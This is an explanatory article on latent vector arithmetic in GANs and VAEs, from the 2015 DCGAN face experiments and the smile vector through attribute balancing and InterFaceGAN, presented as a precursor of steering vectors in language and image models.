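# Latent vector arithmetic in GANs and VAEs as a precursor of steering vectors

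## Latent spaces, word vectors and linear directions

Latent vector arithmetic edits a neural network's output by adding and subtracting the vectors (lists of numbers) from which the network computes it. In 2015 and 2016, researchers working with networks that generate pictures of faces found that adding the right vector put a smile or glasses on a face. From 2023, others used much the same method to change the tone or subject of text from language models, and called it steering. Both build on a 2013 finding that some differences in meaning between words, such as the one between "man" and "woman", correspond to roughly the same direction wherever they occur in a space of vectors.

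### From random numbers to a picture

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. An image generator makes each image from a latent vector, usually written z. The space of all possible latent vectors is its latent space. A program draws z at random from the prior, a simple distribution fixed in advance. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, where each number in z follows a bell curve around zero, or a uniform distribution, where every value in a fixed range is equally likely.

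Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, described a generator of this kind, the DCGAN, which takes 100 numbers from a uniform prior. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by a matrix and arranges the result as a small grid with many values at each position. Four more layers then enlarge the grid into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, each computing its values from neighbouring values in the previous layer. Training adjusts the layers' weights so that almost any z from the prior produces a plausible image.

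One way to find them is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It pairs the generator G with a second network, the discriminator D, whose output for an image x is the estimated probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise D(x) for real images and lower it for generated ones; the next adjusts the generator's weights so that its images receive a higher probability. In symbols, the two networks pull in opposite directions on a single quantity:

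min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is an average, over training images in the first term and over random draws of z in the second. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the arrangement to counterfeiters and police, and proved that in the ideal case it ends with generated images distributed exactly like the real ones and D equal to ½ everywhere. The generator never receives a training image directly. It receives only a signal, passed back through the discriminator, about how to change its weights, and that signal doesn't specify which z should produce which picture.

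The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is slightly older. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained two networks together: an encoder that goes from image to latent vector and a decoder that goes back. For each image the encoder outputs a small Gaussian cloud in latent space, as a mean and a spread for every coordinate. The training program draws a z from that cloud, and the decoder turns it into an image again. The loss, the number that training pushes down, has two terms:

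loss = reconstruction error + distance of the cloud from the prior

The reconstruction error is large when the decoded image differs from the original. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it grows as the encoder's cloud moves away from the standard Gaussian prior. With the reconstruction error alone, the encoder could place its clouds anywhere, and a z sampled from the prior might land in a region the decoder was never trained on. The second term keeps the clouds where samples from the prior are likely to fall, but makes reconstructions somewhat less accurate.

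A VAE can be used to edit a photograph of a particular person because its encoder maps the photograph to a latent vector, which one can alter and decode. A plain GAN only maps z to an image. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) noted in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* that it cannot reconstruct a given picture, so vector arithmetic in a plain GAN applies only to faces the generator has generated. Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested training an extra network to predict z from an image, and some later GANs include one.

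### The length of a random vector

Nearly all vectors drawn from a high-dimensional prior have about the same length. This is easy to miss because two- and three-dimensional pictures are misleading.

Under a standard Gaussian prior, each of the d coordinates of z has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of z is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 100, the squared length is about 100, give or take 14, and the length is about 10, give or take 0.7. About one draw in two hundred has a length outside the range from 8 to 12. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the same figures for 100 dimensions. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) gives the general rule that when the squared length is divided by its average, its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Lengths also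 cluster under a uniform prior, around 5.8 for 100 coordinates between −1 and 1.

So the draws lie close to the surface of a sphere, and averaging two of them usually gives a vector well inside it. The midpoint of two independent draws has variance ½ in each coordinate, so its length is about √50, or 7, which White puts at more than four standard deviations below the expected length of a draw. *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) simulated a million pairs of points in 100 dimensions and found almost no overlap between the lengths of midpoints and those of ordinary draws. A GAN generator trained only on vectors of length close to 10 can produce visibly worse pictures from vectors of length 7.

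### Arithmetic on words

The idea of adding and subtracting such vectors came from work on language. A word embedding assigns each word a vector that a model learns from text. In "Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations" (2013), Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig examined the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network trained to predict the next word, and found that they could solve analogies by adding and subtracting these vectors.

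An analogy has the form A : B :: C : ?, or "A is to B as C is to what?" If the step from A to B is the same as the step from C to the unknown, then B − A = ? − C, and so

? = C + B − A

Word vectors can answer "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing king + woman − man and finding the word whose vector is nearest to the result, which is "queen". To see why this works, suppose in a toy example that words had only two coordinates, the first for sex (1 male, −1 female) and the second for royalty (1 or 0). Then man is (1, 0), woman is (−1, 0) and king is (1, 1). The sum is (1, 1) + (−1, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), a female royal. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabelled coordinates and the match is approximate, so the method ends by searching for the nearest word. The four words form a parallelogram, and White points out that woman and king can be swapped without changing the answer,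 so "man is to king as woman is to what?" leads to the same sum.

The network was trained only to predict the next word, and the parallelograms emerged as a by-product. The better-known word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), credits the king and queen result to the earlier work and presents models designed to get such sums right more often. Radford and colleagues cite the same example as their reason for trying arithmetic on faces.

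The example makes word-vector arithmetic look more reliable than it is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one named BATS. The BATS figure comes from *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016), which introduced that test. Gladkova and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the standard Google test set and 28.5% on BATS.

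Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. In the Google set, more than half of the questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals, which suit the method. BATS has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations, including synonyms, word endings such as "-less", and animals and their homes. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors built from counts of which words occur together. Depending on how much surrounding text was counted, these vectors solved 69% to 79% of the capital-city questions and none of the animal-home questions, such as matching fox to den. They never got above 25% on male and female pairs such as actor and actress, the relation behind king and queen. The scoring also helps the method a little, because it doesn't allow any of the three words in the question as the answer.

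In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) distinguished two regularities that the standard analogy test conflates. The stronger is a consistent step from each country to its own capital. The weaker is that countries as a group sit apart from cities as a group, so vectors from countries to cities may point in a similar direction even for mismatched pairs, such as France and London. They concluded that the test is flawed but that several popular embeddings do encode real regularities. Together with the BATS results, this supports the claim that some relations between words are close to fixed vectors, though one has to check which.

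### Directions inside a language model

A classic word embedding gives "bank" the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. Later language models compute vectors that depend on context. The numbers that a layer of a network computes for a given input are called its activations. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of activations for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

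The residual stream begins as the token's embedding. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into predictions for the next token. Steering adds a vector to the stream, just as the layers do.

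Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether the old word arithmetic still works on these vectors in Llama-2-7b, Meta's 2023 model. They gave the model each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and saved the vector at the word's last token. Then they computed sums like Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest neighbour among the words of the task was the right answer, in this case Beijing. On the raw vectors, it was right 47% of the time.

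Feucht and colleagues explained this as interference from other information in a word's vector, such as spelling and grammar, that is unrelated to capitals. To filter it out, they used attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one token position to another. Some heads mainly copy the meaning of earlier words, and others copy the literal tokens. They added up the weight matrices of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads, multiplied every word vector by the result, and repeated the vector arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80%. For capital cities, this matched the model's accuracy on the same questions with five worked examples in its prompt. Using the 80 strongest token-copying heads instead improved accuracy on spelling analogies such as code : coding :: dance : dancing, from about 30% on raw vectors to about 80%, according to their summary.

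These scores are not comparable with those on BATS, where the method had to pick the answer from a vocabulary of some 300,000 words. They do suggest that the parallelograms still hold in a small part of a language model's space. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of the transformed vectors did not hurt performance on the tasks the researchers checked. The method failed on other relations, including "opposite of", which a single vector cannot represent. If adding a vector v always turned a word into its opposite, adding it to "possible" would give "impossible", and adding it again should give "possible". That requires v + v = 0, so v would have to be zero.

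The general claim behind all this, the linear representation hypothesis, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is loosely any property or concept that a researcher tries to find or change in the activations, such as sex, sentiment or the language of a text. The term "linear representation hypothesis" was rare until Nelson Elhage and others took it up in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 2 papers that used it that year and 447 in 2025.

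Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. The storage claim is that an activation vector h is approximately a sum x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is its strength. The reading claim is that one can recover each xᵢ from h by a linear operation, meaning a weighted sum of h's coordinates with fixed weights. Vector arithmetic relies on the storage claim, since adding a multiple of vᵢ to h should raise the strength of feature i and leave the other strengths unchanged.

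The hypothesis has a weak form, that some of the features a network uses are directions, and a strong form, that all of them are. Lewis Smith draws this distinction in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith judges the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features provides little evidence about the rest. A single feature with some other shape, such as a circle, is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, and Lee and colleagues question whether it counts as a hypothesis unless researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data on which they mean to test it.

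## The DCGAN face experiment of 2015

Radford and colleagues tried the king-and-queen vector arithmetic on faces. They took the names of some 10,000 people from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and collected 3 million pictures by searching the web for those names. They then ran a face detector on the pictures and trained their model on the roughly 350,000 detected faces with high enough resolution. The face crops had no labels for smiling, glasses or anything else.

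For the smile, the researchers picked nine generated faces: three smiling women, three women with neutral expressions and three neutral men. They averaged the three z vectors in each group and computed

Y = smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

From the vector for "smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man", the generator produced a smiling man. Similarly, "man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses" gave a woman with glasses. Word arithmetic ends with a search for the nearest word, but here the generator draws an image directly from the computed vector, so any errors in the vector carry over into the image.

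Radford and colleagues also made eight neighbours of each result by adding random noise between -0.25 and 0.25 to every coordinate of Y. The noise vector has a length of about 1.4, compared with 5.8 for a typical draw from the prior. The neighbours show that the picture does not depend on the exact values of Y, but they are too close to Y to count as eight more successes.

As a baseline, the researchers did the same arithmetic on the images' pixels. This produced a noisy overlap of faces because the faces were not aligned. When one woman's mouth sits where another's chin is, subtracting one picture from the other leaves traces of both.

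Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and looking right. When they added it in graded amounts to random new faces, the heads turned. This was a harder test than the smile arithmetic because the new faces had not been used to compute the vector. It was also closer to how researchers later used such vectors.

### Why three faces worked better than one

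The arithmetic gave unstable results when it used the latent vector of a single face for each concept, and consistent results when it used the average of three. The paper doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a picture of a smiling woman and a picture of a neutral woman also differ in hairstyle, pose and background, so subtracting one latent vector from the other captures all of these differences along with the smile. Averaging shrinks the accidental differences and keeps what the faces in each group have in common.

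Length may be another reason. The calculation that follows is not in the paper, and Radford and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the faces in the sum are independent draws with mean 0 and variance σ² in each coordinate. Subtracting a vector adds variance just as adding one does, so for single faces

variance of A − B + C = σ² + σ² + σ² = 3σ²

and the sum is √3, or about 1.7, times as long as a normal draw. For the DCGAN that means a length of 10 where the generator has only seen lengths near 5.8. About a third of the coordinates would also fall outside the range from −1 to 1, where no training input ever lay. An average of three draws has variance σ²/3. Combining three such averages gives 3 × σ²/3 = σ², and the length returns to normal, with only about 8% of the coordinates out of range.

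Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, give the general rule that a weighted sum of independent Gaussian latent vectors multiplies their variance by the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 1, −1 and 1 therefore triple the variance, and nine weights of ±⅓ leave it unchanged. The calculation is only approximate for the faces, because the vectors for three smiling women are not independent draws, and averaging them does not shrink whatever they have in common.

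If accidental features were the whole problem, using twelve faces per concept should work better than using three. According to the length explanation, using twelve would produce a vector half as long as normal, and the pictures should get worse unless the vector were rescaled.

Some evidence about length comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step from a random starting vector. Bodin and colleagues averaged the starting vectors for groups of 3 to 25 photographs of the same kind of object and generated pictures from the averages with Stable Diffusion 2.1. A classifier recognised the right kind of object in 0.3% of the pictures. When they rescaled the averages to the usual length of a starting vector, the figure rose to 44.6%.

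The right length is not enough, though. A vector of the usual length with all coordinates equal still produced a failed image. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, found that rescaling repaired averages of a few vectors but not of many. Their vectors, computed backwards from images, shared a small bias. Averaging N of them cancels most of the noise but leaves the bias, so rescaling amplifies that bias by about √N.

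### Removing the windows

In a second experiment in the same paper, Radford and colleagues tested whether the generator of a DCGAN trained on pictures of bedrooms has separate internal machinery for windows. They generated 150 bedroom images and drew 52 boxes by hand around windows. They then looked at a late convolutional layer of the generator, whose activations form a stack of grids called feature maps, each with one value for every position in the image.

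The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that used the activations at each position to predict whether that position lay inside a window's bounding box. Positions inside the boxes were the positive examples, and random positions from the same images were the negative ones. The classifier gave a positive weight to 200 feature maps. The researchers then generated new bedrooms with these maps intact and with all 200 removed at every position.

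Most of the windows disappeared, and the generator often replaced them with similar-looking objects, such as doors or mirrors. The layout of the room stayed much the same, but image quality dropped somewhat. The paper reports no comparison with removing 200 other maps, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in quality is specific to windows.

The face arithmetic, which became the more famous result, changes only the generator's input. The window experiment changes hidden activations, as later steering of language models does, and in that respect it is the closer precursor. However, it deletes activations, whereas steering usually adds a vector to them.

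### How often does it work?

The paper shows one selected set of pictures for each analogy and does not report how many sums the researchers tried or how many failed. It also could not show edits to photographs of real people, because the DCGAN has no encoder.

Ayyubi (2019), in *GANspection*, repeated the arithmetic with the published DCGAN code and a generator trained on CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The sum for glasses gave "some semblance" of a woman wearing them, and the sum for blond hair gave a blond person who was probably a man. The faces were so poor that Ayyubi suspected earlier authors of cherry-picking their samples. That is possible, but the different training set could also explain the poorer results.

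Ayyubi then tried Progressive GAN, a 2017 design that starts training at low resolution and gradually adds layers for finer detail. The smile arithmetic clearly produced a smiling man, and similar arithmetic gave a woman brown, curly hair. The 2015 result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network. But Ayyubi also judged single examples by eye and gave no success rate.

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues used a version of BigGAN trained on scenes such as kitchens and lakes. BigGAN is a 2018 generator that takes a category label along with z. People described in their own words how each of 1,280 directions in latent space changed a picture. The researchers then fitted one direction to each word, assuming that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building".

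To test a word's direction, the researchers showed people a new picture and four altered versions, only one of which used that direction. People chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 39% when the researchers applied a direction from one type of scene to another. It was 44% for the average of two directions, which should add both concepts at once.

Among the most frequent words, people recognised changes matching attributes (nearly all of them colours or levels of light) 79% of the time, but those matching geometric terms such as "angle" only 47%. The test counts whether a viewer could recognise the intended change, so a direction that also altered half the room could still pass.

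### How far a straight path goes

A direction in latent space can produce the intended change over a short distance but stop working if followed too far. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far such directions work in a BigGAN trained on 1,000 categories of photograph. They found each direction by optimization rather than by averaging examples. They edited a generated image G(z) with ordinary software, for instance by zooming in or shifting it sideways, and searched for a vector w that brought G(z + αw) as close as possible to the edited image. The number α sets the size of the edit, and the same w had to work for every image.

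Shifting could move the typical position of an object's centre anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. Realism, measured by FID (Fréchet Inception distance), fell past a vertical shift of about 150 pixels or a zoom of about eight times. FID is the gap between the statistics of generated images and those of a reference set, and a lower FID is better. Pushing further either produced broken pictures or stopped having any effect. For example, a Persian cat stopped growing once it reached a certain size.

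Much of the limit seems to come from the training data. The direction that turned red sports cars blue could not recolour fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the photographs. Across 100 categories, the vector could generally move an attribute further when that attribute varied more in the data, but the correlations were modest, from 0.28 for horizontal shifts to 0.59 for brightness. Variety in the data therefore accounts for roughly 8% to 35% of the differences between categories.

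A small experiment by Jahanian and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained one DCGAN on ordinary handwritten digits and another on digits that they had also shifted, zoomed and rotated. The second could move further along a straight line in latent space before its digits degraded. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, none of their methods produced realistic transformations with a DCGAN, so the success with faces and digits does not extend to every kind of image a DCGAN can learn.

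Jahanian and colleagues also tried curved paths, where a small neural network chooses each step according to the current z. For zooming, the curved paths came closer to the target size but produced less realistic pictures, and overall the straight paths did about as well. This is good evidence that useful straight directions exist in BigGAN for camera movements and colour. It is weaker evidence on whether averaging a few examples would find them, since the search for each w used some 20,000 samples.

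The directions also sometimes changed more than one thing at a time. In Progressive GAN, zooming also altered the lighting, which is an example of entanglement. In BigGAN, brightening an erupting volcano turned it into a dormant one.

### Straight directions in current image generators

Curves worked better than straight lines in an October 2026 study of activations inside FLUX.1, a text-to-image diffusion model. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted the model for five stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They kept the starting noise the same and recorded what one block of the network added to its residual stream. Then they drew a line from the first stage to the last and scored how far each intermediate stage lay off it, from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). Every intermediate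 stage scored above 0.4, and most above 0.7.

In the pictures, too, the hair stayed straight for a while and then abruptly curled as the researchers increased the strength of the straight-line vector. A curve fitted through the five stages produced wavy hair in between, and across all the concepts it lowered the FID from 47.9 to 28.6. For age, whose stages lie closer to a line, the straight-line vector still reached the target.

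The bend is real, but other figures in the paper make it look less pronounced. Even for hair, a straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation along the fitted curve. The curve leaves 47% of the measured change in activations unexplained, compared with 62% for the line. Butt and colleagues call linearity "a local approximation". That is compatible with the BigGAN results, which concern a different space and simpler changes. Zooming in, for example, has no visually distinct intermediate stage comparable to wavy hair.

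In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used a method much closer to that of 2015. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images. They made 100 pairs of images for each of eight concepts, for instance the same person edited to look happier and sadder. They averaged the differences between the paired activations and added the resulting vector while the model generated new images. An AI judge then compared steered and unsteered images without labels showing which was which.

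Averaged over all the strengths tested, the judge found the intended change in 83% of UniAR's pictures, compared with 44% and 43% for the other two models. At 60% of the maximum strength, the effect was above 90% of its peak, and the images kept about 90% of their normal coherence. Vectors computed from pairs of sentences also worked on images, and in UniAR they produced 84% of the effect of vectors computed from images.

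Left and right was the only concept that failed almost everywhere, though image-based vectors in UniAR had moderate success with it. Jahanian and colleagues had shifted objects sideways in BigGAN, but they had searched for a vector that did exactly that. Zeng and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions in an image before subtracting, which probably discards much of the information about where objects are. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the vectors they computed from sentences also failed on left and right.

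## Attribute vectors and the smile vector, 2015 to 2016

Radford and colleagues hand-picked the few faces in each of their averages. A month later, in December 2015, Larsen and colleagues used labels instead. They worked with CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "bangs".

Their model combined a VAE and a GAN, with one network serving as both the VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator. A plain VAE compares the original and decoded images pixel by pixel, so shifting a face slightly to one side counts as a large error. The combined model instead compares the activations that the two images produce in a layer of the discriminator, which gives sharper pictures.

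The labels played no part in training. Afterwards, the researchers ran every photograph through the encoder and computed, for each label,

attribute vector = mean z of images with the attribute − mean z of images without it

This is the difference of means. To put glasses on someone, one encodes the photograph, adds the glasses vector and decodes the sum.

When Larsen and colleagues added the same bangs vector to different faces, the new hair matched each face's own hair in colour and texture, so the decoder must have combined the vector with what z already contained about the hair. They judged these edits by eye and called them "not perfect". They measured attributes only in other models, which received the attributes as an extra input.

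For smiling, each of the two averages covers about 100,000 photographs. Averaging this many nearly eliminates accidental differences in pose or background, which averaging three faces only reduces, but no number of images will remove differences that regularly accompany the attribute. Larsen and colleagues noticed that being male and having a mustache went together in their edited faces. They also warned that the method would have problems with closely correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

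### The smile vector and its gender bias

Tom White, a design lecturer in New Zealand, used the method in a Twitter bot named Smilevector. Engadget covered the bot in June 2016 in *Twitter-bot plasters creepy smiles on celebrities' faces*. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Turning that frown upside down with creative coding*, the bot added smiles to unsmiling faces and removed them from smiling ones. It showed the change as an animation in which the eyes also crinkled and widened.

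In the paper that followed, White credited the difference of means to Larsen and colleagues and named the smile vector. White had noticed in the bot's pictures that removing a smile also made a face look more male. The cause was a correlation between smiling and gender in CelebA, where 17% of all images show smiling men, 31% smiling women, 25% unsmiling men and 27% unsmiling women. White writes that men smile in 42% of their pictures and women in 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the whole dataset. The correct figures, calculated from White's table, are 17/42, or about 40%, for men and 31/58, or about 53%, for women.

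White did not calculate how large the side effect should be, but the table allows an estimate. Suppose that attributes add linearly, so that a face's latent vector contains a vector s if the person is smiling and a vector m if the person is a man, plus other parts unrelated to either. Men make up 17/48 of the smiling faces and 25/52 of the unsmiling ones. Subtracting the two averages gives

smile vector = s + (17/48 − 25/52) m ≈ s − 0.13 m

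Subtracting this vector removes the smile but also shifts the face toward male by 13% of the average difference between women's and men's faces. Doubling the vector for a stronger edit doubles this shift.

To correct this, White copied images from the smaller groups until smiling and unsmiling faces contained the same proportion of men. This makes the two fractions in the formula equal, so the m term disappears. If all four groups end up the same size, the result equals the average of a smile vector computed from the men and one computed from the women. White reported that the gender bias disappeared from the pictures.

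The same calculation gives a much larger overlap between smiling and an open mouth. In CelebA, 36% of the images show a smile with an open mouth, 12% a smile with a closed mouth, 12% an open mouth without a smile and 40% neither. The mouth is open in 36/48 of the smiling images and 12/52 of the others, so the simple smile vector contains the difference, about +0.52, of the open-mouth direction. White balanced these groups to obtain one vector that could open a mouth without adding a smile and another that could add a smile with the mouth closed.

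Balancing needs examples of every combination of attributes, but CelebA has almost no women with mustaches. Rudd, Günther and Boult (2016), in *MOON*, a paper on recognising CelebA's attributes, treated the probability that a face with a mustache is male as approximately 1. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, report that 4.1% of the faces have a mustache and 41.9% are male. With these figures, the linear estimate puts 0.61 of the male direction into the mustache vector, but only 0.10 of the mustache direction into the male vector. Balancing would require copying the few images of women with mustaches thousands of times, and some of those images are probably mislabelled.

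The number of groups also doubles with each attribute balanced. CelebA's forty yes-or-no labels allow about a trillion combinations, far more than its 202,599 images could fill, so researchers can balance only a few attributes.

In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) computed attribute directions in a Progressive GAN with a linear classifier instead of a difference of means. They balanced "smiling" and "male" before computing directions for other attributes, but moving a face along the heavy-makeup direction still sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the hair length.

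### Blurring the training images

VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures, and White wanted to sharpen them with an attribute vector. The obvious approach was to compute a blur vector from CelebA's "blurry" label and subtract it from every z before decoding. This reduced the blur but also made the pictures brighter.

White concluded that the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call a dark image blurry. The images labelled blurry were therefore darker on average than the rest, so subtracting the blur vector brightened an image as well as sharpening it. Balancing could not correct this because CelebA has no label for brightness.

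CelebA's "Blurry" label is unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and checked whether both copies had the same labels. "Blurry" was the least consistent of the 40 labels, differing in 154 pairs, about half as many as random labelling would produce. Some of these differences may be correct, since one copy can be more compressed than the other. The result also doesn't show that labellers confused darkness with blur. Photographs taken in poor light are often blurred, and a real correlation would brighten the pictures just as a labelling error would.

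White avoided the problem by running a large set of training images through a blur filter. White then encoded the originals and the blurred copies and subtracted one average from the other. Every person, pose and background appears once in each set, so their effects cancel, as do those of unlabeled attributes. The resulting synthetic vector sharpened the pictures without the unwanted brightening, again judged by eye.

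A synthetic vector requires a program that can make the change, and no filter for smiling is as simple as the ones for blur. In *Neural Puppet*, a conference demonstration, White (2016) instead let visitors supply the pair by having two photographs taken of themselves. The difference between the two latent vectors became a new attribute vector for use on other pictures. Using the same person keeps the face constant, but a single pair allows no averaging to remove accidental changes in pose or light.

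### Keeping the length constant

White's paper also deals with the path from one face to another. To avoid the drop in length from 10 to about 7 halfway along a straight line, White used spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula that Ken Shoemake introduced in 1985 for animating rotations:

slerp(q₁, q₂; μ) = [sin((1 − μ)θ) / sin θ] q₁ + [sin(μθ) / sin θ] q₂

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and μ runs from 0 at the first to 1 at the second. Random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so θ is close to 90° and both weights at the midpoint are about 0.71. The midpoint's squared length is then about 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, so its length stays at about 10.

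White compared straight and spherical paths between the same endpoints in a DCGAN. Only the straight paths produced weak images near the middle.

Slerp interpolates between two faces, so it does not correct the change in length caused by adding a smile vector. This change hardly matters for small edits. Adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to z increases the length of z only from 10 to 10.4, but adding one of length 10 increases it to 14, well outside the range used in training.

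### Detecting a smile and adding one

White used attribute vectors as classifiers so that he could compare them without judging images by eye. The dot product of the smile vector and an encoded face, which is the sum of the products of their coordinates, gives a smile score. The score is higher the more the two vectors point the same way, and any face that scores above a chosen threshold counts as smiling. White named this method AtDot. It needs labels to compute the attribute vector, but the underlying model trains without them.

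AtDot's average accuracy across CelebA's 40 attributes was 86% with a VAE and 84% with a GAN that had an encoder. The best method trained with labels in White's comparison scored 87%. Rudd and colleagues had reached 90.9% earlier that year, but AtDot still looks impressive for such a simple method.

However, many of the attributes are rare. Only 2.3% of the faces have the label "bald", so a program that always answers no is right about 98% of the time. Always giving the more common answer is right 80.6% of the time on average across all 40 attributes, based on the frequencies in Zhang and colleagues. The table below compares this baseline with White's results. The baseline comes from the training images, so small differences mean little.

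| Accuracy in % | Always the commoner answer | AtDot, VAE | AtDot, GAN | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 attributes | 81 | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| Seven most evenly split attributes | 55 | 79 | 72 | 90 |
| Smiling | 52 | 87 | 68 | 92 |
| Bald | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Wearing a necklace | 88 | 88 | 88 | 71 |

For about half of the attributes, AtDot with the VAE does no more than one percentage point better than the baseline. The supervised method falls below the baseline on some attributes, such as necklaces, which lowers its average and makes AtDot look nearly as good. The comparison is fairer on the seven most evenly split attributes, which include smiling, maleness and an open mouth, where AtDot does much better than guessing but much worse than the supervised method.

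Supervised classifiers benefit from the base rates too. When Rudd and colleagues gave yes and no cases equal weight, their network's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 78.6%. Wrong labels add to the uncertainty about rare attributes. Wu and colleagues checked 500 faces labeled "bald" and judged that 43% were not bald.

White called classification a surrogate task, and a vector that detects an attribute well may still edit it badly. Detection can use anything that tends to accompany the attribute. Women in CelebA smile more often than men, so a smile vector that also points partly towards women may detect smiles slightly better, but editing a face with it also changes the person's apparent sex.

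A smile vector can also edit faces even when it detects smiles poorly. With the GAN, AtDot recognised smiling only 68% of the time, yet White's pictures from the same GAN show smiles changing as faces move along the smile vector. Detection depends on where the encoder places a photograph, while editing also depends on what the generator does with the altered vector.

### Subtracting one direction from another

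InterFaceGAN, a later method, corrects the vector after it is computed, whereas balancing changes the data beforehand. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN and used a classifier to score them for pose, smiling, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and used 70% of these to fit a flat boundary between the two groups in latent space. The attribute's direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary. An edit replaces z with z + αn.

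The dot product of two such directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. It was close to 0 between smiling and pose, but 0.49 between age and gender and 0.52 between gender and glasses. Making a face older therefore tended to make it male as well. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtracted from one direction its projection on the other:

new n₁ = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

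The dot product of the new direction with n₂ is n₁ · n₂ − n₁ · n₂ = 0, so moving a face along it doesn't change the face's position along n₂. For glasses and gender, the new direction is about 85% as long as n₁. To hold several attributes fixed, one subtracts the projection of n₁ onto the space spanned by their directions.

*Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of the projection by scoring Progressive GAN faces with a classifier before and after each edit. Without the projection, the glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.386 and the scores for gender, smiling and age by an average of 0.205. With the projection, it changed the glasses score by 0.231 and the other three by an average of 0.055, so the side effects per unit of intended change fell by more than half. For smiling, which was barely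 entangled with the other attributes before the projection, the intended effect hardly changed.

Doubinsky and colleagues then took a plain difference of means between balanced groups of generated faces, in effect combining White's balancing with the method of Larsen and colleagues. This did about as well as the projection, with smaller side effects for glasses and smiling but larger ones for gender and age. It also caused smaller side effects than the linear classifier that InterFaceGAN uses when both methods used the same balanced data. As with White's method, the groups can be balanced only on labelled attributes.

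The projection has the same restriction, since it needs a direction for every attribute it is meant to protect. It also does not help with long edits. Shen and colleagues found that faces no longer looked like the same person when edits moved them too far from the boundary.

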